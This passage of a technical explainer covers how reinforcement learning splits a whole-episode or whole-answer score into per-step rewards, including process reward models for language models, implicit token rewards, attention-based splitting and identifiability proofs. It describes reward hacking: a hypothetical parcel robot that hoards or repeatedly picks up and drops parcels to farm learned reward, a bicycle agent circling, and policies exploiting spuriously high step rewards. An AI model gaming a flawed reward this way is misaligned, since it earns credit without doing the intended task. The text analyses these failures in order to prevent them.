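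A different variant adds uncertainty to the step rewards. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, give each step a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both of which depend on the state and action. For each step in turn, they subtract sampled rewards for all the other steps from the score. The remainder $\tilde r$ is what this step would have to be worth for the total to come out right, and the loss for the step is

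$$\log\sigma + \frac{(\tilde r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a given remainder, the loss is smallest when $\sigma=|\tilde r-\mu|$, so steps with poor predictions get a large $\sigma$ and have less influence on the fit. If every $\sigma$ is 1 and the sampling adds no noise, the method reduces to least squares on the sum. It therefore still makes the same assumption about how steps make up the score.

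Xiao and Jiao motivate their method by measuring the correlation between consecutive rewards in standard benchmarks. It is 0.92 in a hopping task and about 0.01 in a reaching task. They take high values as evidence that methods which score each step separately miss dependencies between steps. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action will also change slowly if the state does, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a step's reward depends on earlier steps.

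*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, so that some steps can count for more in the score than others. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies health apps that make several activity suggestions a day. All of a day's suggestions jointly affect one reward, the user's commitment to being active, and the algorithm maximises the daily rewards without dividing them among the suggestions.

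*RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes reward across segments of a language model's written reasoning and still requires return-equivalence. Several variants of GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, reweight the reward for individual tokens without meeting that requirement. According to *RREDCoT*, this changes which policy is optimal.

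## How do language models get step rewards from judgements of whole answers?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. Feedback usually applies to the finished answer. A rater prefers one answer to another, or a program called a verifier compares the final number with the known solution. The last token then gets all the reward.

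Policy-gradient algorithms can train on such scores. A common version samples several answers to the same question and computes an advantage for each, which is its score minus the average score of the others. If one answer in four is right, it has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has −1/3. Every token gets its answer's advantage. If the reasoning in a 1,000-token wrong answer is sound until token 600, the update still makes the first 599 tokens less likely. Correct answers that contain the same sound steps will eventually offset this, but it may take many of them. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

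Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also note in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that an answer gets the full score even if it reaches the right result through faulty reasoning. Dividing the score better among the steps cannot fix this problem, because the total is already too high.

### What counts as a step?

Tokens have clear boundaries, but a single token may be half a word, which is hard to assign a value to. A line of a calculation is easier to judge, but as Cui and colleagues note, text doesn't come divided into reasoning steps, so someone has to decide where each one ends. Short phrases are a compromise between tokens and reasoning steps. For an agent that browses websites or plays a game, the natural step is one turn, meaning the model's reasoning and the action that follows it.

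Whatever the unit, the state contains all the text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts $50{,}257^{512}$ possible states for GPT-2, a small early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using a window of 512 tokens. Two answers to a question soon diverge and never share a state again. A reward that depends on the state can therefore divide each answer's score among its steps in a different way, the same freedom that adding a memory introduced in the driving example. Labels on whole answers don't determine this division without some further assumption or measurement.

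### Labels from people, and copied labels

The most direct remedy is to pay people to mark every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) did this for mathematics and defined a step's reward as its correctness. A model trained on such labels is a process reward model in the original sense. Each label constrains only one step, and the step rewards don't have to add up to any particular total. A step can be marked correct or incorrect whether or not the final answer is right.

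Step labels are expensive, and a policy in training keeps producing new answers that need them. Rewarding correctness can also be a mistake, because, as Cui and colleagues observe, an incorrect step sometimes helps by ruling out an approach.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several ways to train these models without step labels. Perhaps the simplest is *FreePRM* (2025), which labels every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. In multiple-instance learning terms, a wrong answer is a bag containing at least one error, and *FreePRM* labels every item in the bag as an error. The labels therefore don't distinguish between steps in the same answer. To absorb the resulting noise, *FreePRM* lets the model put some probability on a step being neither correct nor incorrect.

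### Finishing the answer many times

Another method measures each step by what can follow it. *Math-Shepherd*, a system from 2023, takes a solution up to step $t$ and has a language model finish it $N$ times. A checker then marks each completed solution $c_i=1$ if its final answer is correct and $c_i=0$ otherwise. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, describe two ways to turn these completions, or rollouts, into a label for the step:

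$$l_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_i c_i, \qquad l_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_i .$$

The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, and the soft label is the share of completions that succeed. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels, so nobody needs to run completions for new answers.

This does constrain single steps. All $N$ completions share the text up to step $t$ and differ only afterwards, so comparing the success rate before and after a step separates its effect from the effect of later ones. But the label measures a particular model's chance of succeeding from that point, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. If the model recovers from a certain mistake 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions will succeed with probability $1-0.8^8$, or about 83%, so the hard label usually marks the mistake as a good step. On a difficult problem,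 a sound step can also get a bad label. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time after such a step, all eight completions fail about 66% of the time, and both labels are zero.

The soft label estimates a Q-value (the expected final score), so adding the labels up makes little sense. Three steps with a label of 0.5 would total 1.5, more than a single step with a label of 1. Yuan and colleagues instead reward the change in value, as *RUDDER* does with its forecasts:

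$$r_t = q_t - q_{t-1} .$$

The rewards then add up to the final score minus the starting value. Every answer to a question has the same starting value, so subtracting it doesn't change how the answers rank. In the driving example, half of all drives score 1, so the value is 0.5 both before and after the car indicates, and indicating gets a reward of zero, as it should. *RUDDER* gave indicating a reward of 0.5 only because it set the forecast before the first step to zero.

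Cost is the main objection. Ten steps with eight completions each require 80 generated solutions per question.

### Rewards hidden in a ratio of probabilities

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels by restricting the form of the reward model. They use two language models: a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed, and a model $\pi_\theta$, which training adjusts. The score of an answer $y$ is

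$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale (0.05 in their experiments). An answer scores above zero if the adjusted model is more likely to write it than the reference model is. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm breaks into a sum over tokens:

$$r(y)=\sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

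where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each $r_t$ serves as a token's reward, and the reward for a reasoning step is the sum over its tokens. Training needs only a label $l$ for the answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not:

$$L = -\,l\ln\sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\ln\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With pairs of answers, one can fit the difference between their scores with the Bradley–Terry model instead. That version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training language models on preferences.

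The token rewards always add up to the answer's learned score, and the label constrains only this total. The loss has the same gradient with respect to each token's reward, as it did for each step's reward in a preferred clip.

However, the restricted form prevents training from raising the rewards of all possible next tokens together, because their probabilities in any state must sum to 1. In the driving example, the car always indicates first, so the reference model gives that step a probability of 1. The adjusted model cannot give it a higher probability, so its reward cannot be positive, whereas all four methods in the earlier table gave it a positive reward.

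Yuan and colleagues prove a more general result. The sum of the rewards up to token $t$ is

$$q_t = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\,\big],$$

where the expectation covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. This is an average of the scores of the finished answers, tilted towards the high ones. If two endings are equally likely and score 1 and 0, the plain average is 0.5. The formula gives 0.62 with $\beta=1$ and 0.97 with $\beta=0.05$, so at the setting they used, an unfinished answer is worth nearly as much as its best likely ending. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, like the soft label, and a very small one gives the maximum, like the hard label.

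They conclude that $q_t$ is an exact expectation of the outcome reward. This is true of the learned score, but the equation is an identity that holds for any two language models, even if neither was trained on labels. It relates the value of a step to the model's scores for every possible ending, and very few of those endings have labels. If all the scores were right, the token rewards would follow from them, but errors in the scores for endings that weren't in the training data carry over to the step values.

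The first evidence for the method comes from tests in which a generator writes 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem and the reward model picks one. Yuan and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest step reward, so the ranking depended on how the total reward was split among the steps as well as on the total. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the DPO version reached an average accuracy of 50.4% over three generators, compared with 47.8% for a model trained on rollout labels for the same data. The version with the loss above scored 48.4%, and the rollout method needed 38.8 times as much computation as that version to collect data and train.

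One of their control experiments makes the gain look smaller. Ranking the solutions by the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model, gave 45.8% without any reward training. A second stage of training on step labels brought no further improvement. But Yuan and colleagues warn that these labels, which came from rollouts, were noisy, so careful human labels might still help.

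### From ranking answers to training the model

Cui and colleagues use the same token rewards to train a policy, in a method named PRIME. In each round the policy writes four answers per question and the verifier marks them. The reward model updates on those marks and then supplies token rewards. It starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first every token reward is zero. Leaving out baselines and discounting, the advantage of a token is

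$$A_t = r_o(y) + \sum_{s\ge t} r_s ,$$

where $r_o(y)$ is the verifier's mark. At the first token this equals the mark plus the learned score of the whole answer. PRIME therefore does not preserve the original totals as *RUDDER* does. It adds a second opinion about the answer, and where that opinion is wrong, the training target is wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that summing imperfect step rewards lets a model exploit steps whose rewards are spuriously high. Updating the reward model on fresh answers is meant to limit this.

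The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked examples. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the verifier's marks alone. PRIME scored 78.2% on MATH-500, compared with 73.2% for verifier-only training, but both methods scored 20.0% on the AIME 2024 competition. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531. It used no extra labels, so the improvement came from using the same marks differently.

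*rePIRL* (2026) learns a process reward model by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. It describes PRIME as a simplified version of its method that makes extra assumptions.

### Rewards for an agent's turns

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, apply the ratio to whole turns. If $a_t$ is the agent's reasoning and action at turn $t$, and $o_{1:t}$ is what it has observed by then, the reward is

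$$r_t = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t})} .$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, and the reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest snapshot of the policy, not a fixed model. The reward model trains on pairs of trajectories in which a verifier or scoring model has judged one better than the other. Each trajectory's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of its turn rewards. As before, no single turn has its own label.

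The policy update uses these rewards more cautiously than PRIME does. It standardises them across all turns of all sampled trajectories, then adds each turn's standardised reward to the advantage of the whole trajectory. It doesn't add the rewards of later turns, so a high reward on one turn doesn't raise the credit of earlier turns. After standardisation, the rewards no longer add up to the trajectory's score.

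On WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits an instruction, a Qwen2.5-7B agent trained with turn rewards succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm without turn rewards and 81.5% for PRIME. On a box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. Gains were smaller in SOTOPIA, a test of social conversations in which GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, a Llama-3.1-8B agent's rating rose from 7.92 to 8.06 out of 10 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o.

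Liu and colleagues also tried token rewards in their own method. In a single run on WebShop, success was 82.0% with token rewards and 89.1% with turn rewards. They think very fine-grained rewards add noise that builds up over long interactions.

### Rewards for phrases

A single answer has no turns, but a reward model can score phrases of a few words instead of tokens. One way to find the phrases is to cut where the next token is hard to predict. In the middle of a word or a stock expression, a language model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. At the start of a new thought, it spreads the probability over many. Entropy measures this spread:

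$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v\mid y_{<t})\ln p(v\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A new phrase begins wherever $H_t$ exceeds a chosen cutoff, and a lower cutoff gives shorter phrases.

Ordinary preferences between whole answers are enough to train the model. If an answer has $K$ phrases with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, its score can be their average,

$$e(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k ,$$

and the Bradley–Terry model compares the averages of two answers. Averaging keeps an answer from winning just because it is long. The preference constrains only the average, so the division among phrases again depends on how the network generalises from phrases that recur in many answers.

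Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, however, so a long, poor answer can again outscore a short, good one. Four phrases worth 1 each total 4, while ten worth 0.5 each total 5. Subtracting a typical reward from each phrase's reward helps. If the typical reward is 0.75, the totals become 1 and −2.5, so the short answer scores higher. Typical rewards differ between the beginning and the end of an answer, so the amount subtracted should depend on the phrase's position. Each phrase's reward can then be split evenly among its tokens.

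Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, did better on three chat benchmarks when trained with rewards for phrases than with rewards for tokens, sentences or whole answers. But when the phrases were scored by a reward model that had learned to judge only whole answers, Phi-3-mini did worse than it had before training, so a reward model that can judge whole answers evidently can't always judge parts of them.

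### Splitting the score by attention

Chan and colleagues never ask the reward model to judge a part. They take an ordinary reward model, trained on preferences between whole answers, and look at how it arrives at its score. Such models use attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted average over the tokens of a text. The weights in the last layer show how much each token feeds into the final prediction. Averaged over the layer's parallel attention units and rescaled, they give a share $\alpha_t$ for each token of the answer, with $\sum_t \alpha_t = 1$. The token rewards are

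$$\hat r_t = b\,\alpha_t\, r(y) \;+\; (1-b)\,r(y)\,\mathbf 1[t=T],$$

where $T$ is the last token and $b$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the score to spread out. With $b=1$, an answer that scores 2 and has shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 yields rewards of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

The rewards add up to $r(y)$ for every answer and every $b$, so the optimal policies are the same as for the undivided score. Chan and colleagues prove this by treating the split as potential-based shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to the reward given so far. The usual theorem doesn't quite apply, because that $\Phi$ isn't zero at the end of an answer and depends on text the model hasn't written yet, but the conclusion still follows from the equal totals.

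The preference data never constrained how the score is divided among tokens. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If a good answer contains one bad sentence and the reward model attends to it closely, that sentence gets a large positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They tested the method on three tasks. When GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with the method, 7.21 with the undivided score and 6.60 with an equal split in the style of Gangwani and colleagues. For a six-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the averages, in the same order, were 9.18, 9.03 and 9.03. For a seven-billion-parameter chat model they were 6.55, 5.78 and 6.44, so an equal split achieved most of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered. These figures are learned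 rewards, and a higher learned reward does not necessarily mean a better answer. However, an automated judge preferred the attention-trained chat model's answers to those of the model trained on the undivided score 69% of the time.

*SCAR* (2025) objects that attention is only a heuristic proxy for importance and proposes Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A text segment's share is how much adding it raises the score, averaged over all possible orders of adding the segments. The shares add up to the full answer's score minus the score of an empty answer, and unlike attention weights, they can be negative. But computing them requires scores for answers with segments missing, and the raters compared only complete answers.

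## What does segment feedback leave open, and what can a policy exploit?

The methods described above divide the same scores among steps in different ways, and the scores alone don't determine which division is right. A policy can exploit the learned reward even if raters never make mistakes, each score is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, and the learned reward fits every score perfectly. Linear algebra shows when this can happen.

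### Segments as lists of counts

Efroni and colleagues describe a trajectory by its counts of each state and action, and Du and colleagues do the same for a segment $\tau$. The segment's score is the dot product $\phi^\tau \cdot r$, where $\phi^\tau$ is its vector of counts. A policy's vector $\phi^\pi$ holds its expected counts over an episode. Without discounting, the policy's expected return is $\phi^\pi \cdot r$.

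Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ be the vectors of the labelled segments and $G_1,\dots,G_n$ their scores. A learned reward $\hat r$ with error $e=\hat r-r$ fits all the scores exactly if

$$\phi_i\cdot e = 0 \quad\text{for every } i .$$

The error in a policy's return is $\phi^\pi\cdot e$. If $\phi^\pi$ lies in the span of the labelled vectors, so that $\phi^\pi=\sum_i c_i\phi_i$ for some numbers $c_i$, this error is zero, and the policy's return is $\sum_i c_i G_i$ under every reward that fits the labels. If $\phi^\pi$ lies outside the span, some $e$ is orthogonal to all the labelled vectors but not to $\phi^\pi$. Adding a multiple of that $e$ to the reward doesn't change how well it fits any label, but can move the policy's learned return to any value unless something else limits the step rewards.

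Labels therefore determine a policy's return if and only if its expected counts lie in the span of the labelled segments' count vectors. They are enough to rank two policies correctly if the difference between the policies' expected count vectors lies in that span. Comparisons work the same way, except that each pair of segments contributes only the difference between its two count vectors to the span.

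The variety of the segments matters more than their number. Ten thousand clips of the same routine contribute only one vector. A trajectory scored as a whole also contributes one, but scoring it in pieces can contribute more, because each piece may contain a different mixture of steps. This is one way to understand the remark in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that preferences over full trajectories can bring credit-assignment problems that shorter segments resolve.

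In a large environment, nobody could label enough segments to cover every combination of state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* assumes that each step's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. A segment's feature vector is then the sum of its steps' features, and $d$ segments with linearly independent vectors determine the reward everywhere, including for steps that no rater has seen. This works only if the true reward has this form. A neural network also generalizes from labelled steps to similar ones, but without a fixed list of features there is no simple test for which rewards the labels have determined.

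### A robot that only picks up parcels

Suppose a robot's possible steps are picking up a parcel, delivering one, and idling. Delivering has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The robot can hold several parcels, and the reward model gives every pick-up the same reward. The data contain only "pick up, deliver" segments, which score 1, and "idle, idle" segments, which score 0.

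With $p$, $d$ and $i$ for the three rewards, the labels give $p+d=1$ and $2i=0$. Every solution has the form

$$p=t,\qquad d=1-t,\qquad i=0 .$$

The true reward has $t=0$, but a model with $t=0.9$ also fits the data with no error. It gives a reward of 0.9 for picking up and 0.1 for delivering.

The robot now acts for four steps. If it picks up and delivers twice, its counts are $(2,2,0)$, which is twice a labelled vector, so every exact fit gives it the correct return of 2. If it picks up four parcels and delivers none, its counts are $(4,0,0)$, which is outside the span. The learned return is then $4t$, or 3.6, but the true return is 0, so an agent that maximises this learned reward will stop delivering.

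The exploit earns more predicted reward than delivering for any $t$ above 0.5. The regression that Efroni and colleagues use would converge to the smallest rewards that fit, which are 0.5 for each step, as its penalty shrinks to zero. Preferring small rewards avoids the worst fits, but here four pick-ups would earn the same as two deliveries, so the robot would have no reason to deliver anything.

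A single label on "pick up, pick up" solves the problem. That segment scores 0, so $2t=0$ and only the true reward remains. A label on "pick up, idle" would also work. Raters don't need to see the exploit, as long as they see a segment in which the number of pickups differs from the number of deliveries.

Even the robot's ordinary work would be enough to determine $t$ if the software cut it differently. Cutting "pick up, deliver, pick up, deliver" into two equal halves gives the same equation twice, but a cut after the first step gives a segment that contains only a pick-up, and its score of 0 determines $t$.

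*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* finds little benefit in choosing where to cut segments based on the steps that occur. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the steps' features affect its bound only through logarithmic factors, and segments of equal length do best. But the agent in that analysis keeps receiving labels, whereas a frozen reward model gets no new ones. If the agent began to hoard parcels, its next segment would be "pick up, pick up", and the label would correct the reward.

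An algorithm can also choose what data to collect so as to avoid such gaps. For exact or noisy sums, Du and colleagues use E-optimal experimental design, which chooses observations to make the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ as large as possible. An eigenvalue of zero means that the labels give no information about some combination of step rewards, as with $t$ in the example. A very small eigenvalue is nearly as bad when scores are noisy, because the noise can outweigh the little information the labels give.

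### Potential-based shaping is harmless

The size of an error in the step rewards is a poor predictor of the harm it does. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of work on this problem, points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart numerically and still rank all policies in the same order, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders. For example, the rewards $0.001\,r$ and $-0.001\,r$ hardly differ at any step, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

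Large errors are harmless if they cancel over an episode, as they do in potential-based shaping. Over an episode that visits the states $s_0,\dots,s_T$, the amounts that shaping adds come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and $\Phi$ is zero at the terminal state. What remains depends only on where the episode started. All policies that start there gain or lose the same amount, so they keep their order. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, proves the same thing state by state. The value of each state falls by $\Phi(s)$ whichever action the agent takes, so the differences between actions don't change.

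The idea comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also prove that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

A badly chosen potential can still delay convergence and waste exploration, although the optimal policy stays the same, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). A much better choice is to set $\Phi$ to the best return obtainable from each state. The shaped reward then equals the optimal advantage, as Knox and colleagues showed in 2023. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the agent can choose well by looking at the immediate reward alone.

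### When the steps come apart

The robot's wrong reward can be a case of shaping. Suppose the robot can hold only one parcel and must deliver it before picking up another. Let $\Phi$ be 0.9 when it holds a parcel and 0 when it doesn't, with no discounting. Shaping then adds 0.9 to the reward for picking up and subtracts 0.9 from the reward for delivering, which turns the true rewards of 0 and 1 into the learned rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Both labelled segments begin and end with empty hands, so their scores couldn't reveal the change. The robot's behaviour can't reveal it either, because the robot delivers once for every pick-up, apart from a last parcel that it may still be holding when time runs out.

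Now suppose the robot can also drop a parcel on the floor. Proper shaping would subtract 0.9 for dropping, because the robot's hands are empty afterwards. But no labelled segment contains a drop, and a network might well give it a reward of 0. The robot could then pick up and drop the same parcel repeatedly, earning 0.9 each time. The error in the rewards for picking up and delivering is the same as before, but the robot can now exploit it by repeatedly picking up a parcel without delivering it.

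Something very similar happened in an early reinforcement learning experiment, where an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk about the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, explains that Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal without punishing it for moving away. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that don't come from a potential function.

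### A constant added to every step

Exact scores would reveal a constant $c$ added to every step reward, because the score of a $k$-step segment would change by $kc$. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal it, which is why the 2017 method had to set the zero point separately. The constant matters only if the agent can affect the length of the episode. In that case, it can lead the agent to prolong an episode it should end, or end one it should prolong.

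Knox and colleagues illustrate this in their 2022 paper with a grid in which each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, but it doesn't change the probability of preferring one segment to another of equal length. If the goal is five steps away, going straight there now earns 5, while wandering for 100 steps earns 100, so the optimal policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

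They also met the problem in practice, on grid worlds with episodes of varying length. Rewards learned under the summed-reward assumption performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they added a fix, whether the preferences were synthetic or human. They suspect this problem partly explains why researchers so often force all episodes to have the same length.

In a task that never ends, a constant is just another case of potential-based shaping. With a discount factor below 1, setting $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state gives

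$$\gamma\Phi-\Phi=(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=c .$$

This fails when the task has a terminal state, because $\Phi$ has to be zero there. The agent can then change the total by reaching that state earlier or later.

Comparing segments of different lengths would expose the constant. If one segment is one step longer than the other, adding $c$ to every step's reward changes the difference between their total rewards by $c$.

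### What raters' mistakes reveal

Comparisons from raters who always choose the segment with the higher sum are less informative than noisy ones, because they show which sum is larger but not by how much.

Knox and colleagues (2022) define when comparisons are sufficient. Their definition uses an infinite dataset in which a given model of the rater repeatedly labels every possible pair of $n$-step segments. The model is identifiable if every reward that best fits this dataset has the same optimal policies as the true reward, for every task and every $n$. They show by counterexample that the summed-reward model is not identifiable.

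In one counterexample, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins $w$ half the time and loses 10 otherwise. For any positive $w$, a rater who makes no mistakes ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing. The rater's comparisons are therefore the same for $w=11$ and $w=9$, even though the agent should take the gamble in the first case, where it is worth 0.5 on average, and refuse it in the second, where it is worth −0.5.

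A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model would sometimes prefer the safe outcome to a win, and the frequency of this mistake would identify $w$. But the mistake would occur in only about one in 60,000 comparisons for $w=11$ and one in 8,100 for $w=9$. A few thousand labels may therefore be too few to estimate $w$, even though infinite data would identify it.

The problem also arises without chance. Another counterexample has a deterministic choice between a short route and a long one, where the long route has one more step than the segments that raters compare. Suppose segments are one step long, the short route is a single step with a penalty of 10, and the long route has two steps. If each step of the long route has a penalty of 4, the total is 8 and the long route is better. If each has a penalty of 6, the total is 12 and the short route is better. In both cases, each step of the long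 route looks better than the short route's single step, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10, and no segment is long enough to show the long route's total. The same construction works for segments of any fixed length.

One-step segments also leave the discount factor undetermined, because it affects only later steps. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 now or 2 after two steps. Waiting is better with $\gamma=0.9$, which makes the later reward worth 1.62, but worse with $\gamma=0.5$, which makes it worth 0.5. Comparisons of single steps fit both discount factors equally well. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models have one-step segments, since each answer counts as a single action.

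### What unlimited data would determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* classifies what different kinds of feedback cannot determine about the reward, given unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues treat each kind as a function of the true reward and ask which other rewards would produce the same output. The table below gives their results for feedback on trajectories. They call segments "fragments" and let them have any length.

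| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with $\Phi=0$ at every starting state; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of all fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |
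| Error-free comparisons of all fragments | Always the scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, more |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, potential-based shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |

The first three kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they came from, because what they leave open doesn't change which policies are optimal there. Error-free comparisons are not always enough, as the gamble illustrates.

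Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments determine the reward almost completely, including any additive constant. The grid result differs because the segments there all had the same length, whereas Skalse and colleagues allow a single step to be compared with an empty fragment. The probability of preferring the step is then a logistic function of its reward alone, so the comparisons reveal the reward directly. It is hard to imagine asking a person to make such a comparison.

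The parcel robot doesn't contradict the classification either. With unlimited data, some segments would have shown it picking up several parcels in a row. The exploit depended on which segments were in the data, and Skalse and colleagues leave finite datasets to future work. With summed feedback, then, most of the danger comes from what the labelled sample omits, and much less from what sums can't reveal even with unlimited data.

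Changing the environment can make previously harmless ambiguity matter. If the robot trains in a building with a locked room, the rewards for actions inside that room have no effect on training, but they matter once someone unlocks the door.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for feedback based on Q-values, the expected returns of actions. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the outcomes have the same average as 11 and −9, so both pairs give the action the same Q-value. If the second outcome stops occurring, the action is worth 1 under the first pair and 11 under the second. In general, when rewards depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the state and action, the learned reward can take any value wherever the environment's behaviour changes.

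### Windows along the policy's path

Real raters usually see clips of one fixed length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, but a short calculation answers much of this question when the feedback is the exact sum of per-step rewards.

Take the path that a trained policy follows, and let $e_t$ be the error in the learned reward at step $t$. Suppose that in every window of $k$ consecutive steps on this path, the errors add up to zero. Two neighbouring windows give

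$$e_t+e_{t+1}+\dots+e_{t+k-1}=0,\qquad e_{t+1}+\dots+e_{t+k-1}+e_{t+k}=0 .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $e_{t+k}=e_t$, so the errors repeat with period $k$. They may be large, but they sum to zero over each cycle.

An episode of at least $k$ steps can be divided into complete windows, with $m<k$ steps left over. The complete windows contribute no error, so the total error is the sum of the errors on the leftover steps. If no single step has an error larger than $E$, the total is at most $mE$. The errors on those $m$ steps would also cancel against the errors on the other $k-m$ steps in the cycle, so the total is also at most $(k-m)E$. The smaller bound is at most $kE/2$.

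For clips of 25 steps, the length used in the Atari experiments of 2017, the error in an episode's return is at most $12E$, however long the episode is. The policy can gain a little by ending the episode at a favourable point in the cycle, but it can't accumulate false reward indefinitely.

While the parcel robot alternates between picking up and delivering, the per-step errors are 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9, and each two-step window has the right sum. If the robot stops after an odd number of steps, it gains at most 0.9. If it picks up parcels without delivering them, each two-step window has an error of 1.8, and the total error grows with every step. A policy that gains more than the limit must therefore have passed through a window with the wrong sum, and a correct label on that window would reveal the error.

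The condition applies to the windows on the trained policy's path, which may look nothing like the labelled ones, so a perfect fit to old data doesn't show that it holds. Small errors can also add up. If each window can be wrong by up to 0.5, a 1,000-step episode with 40 complete windows of 25 steps could have a total error of 20 if all the errors have the same sign. The condition doesn't cover episodes shorter than one window, because no complete window fits inside them.

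Comparisons determine the window sums only up to a common constant. The errors then repeat around a constant $c$, so the total error over an episode of $T$ steps includes $cT$. As before, this term does no harm if all episodes have the same length.

Exact scores for segments of both $k$ and $k+1$ steps would remove even the repeating errors. If the learned rewards have the right sum over a window of $k$ steps and over the same window with one more step, the reward for the extra step must also be right.

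### Rewards that cancel and rewards that accumulate

The robot could collect more reward by repeating pick-ups because its learned reward model gave the same amount each time, whatever had happened before. By contrast, rewards for changes in a forecast, as in *RUDDER*, add up to the last forecast, $g_T$. Their total exceeds the true score $G$ by $g_T-G$, so errors in earlier forecasts change when the agent receives reward but not how much it receives in total.

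Suppose the forecast rises to 0.9 after the first pick-up, because a delivery usually follows. It stays at 0.9 for the next two pick-ups, then falls to 0 after the fourth, when no time is left for a delivery. The rewards are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.9, which sum to 0, whereas the fixed reward per pick-up gave a total of 3.6. If the network's forecast wrongly stays at 0.9 after time has run out, the robot's total is 0.9. That is still less than the 2 it would get for making two deliveries, provided that the network predicts their score correctly.

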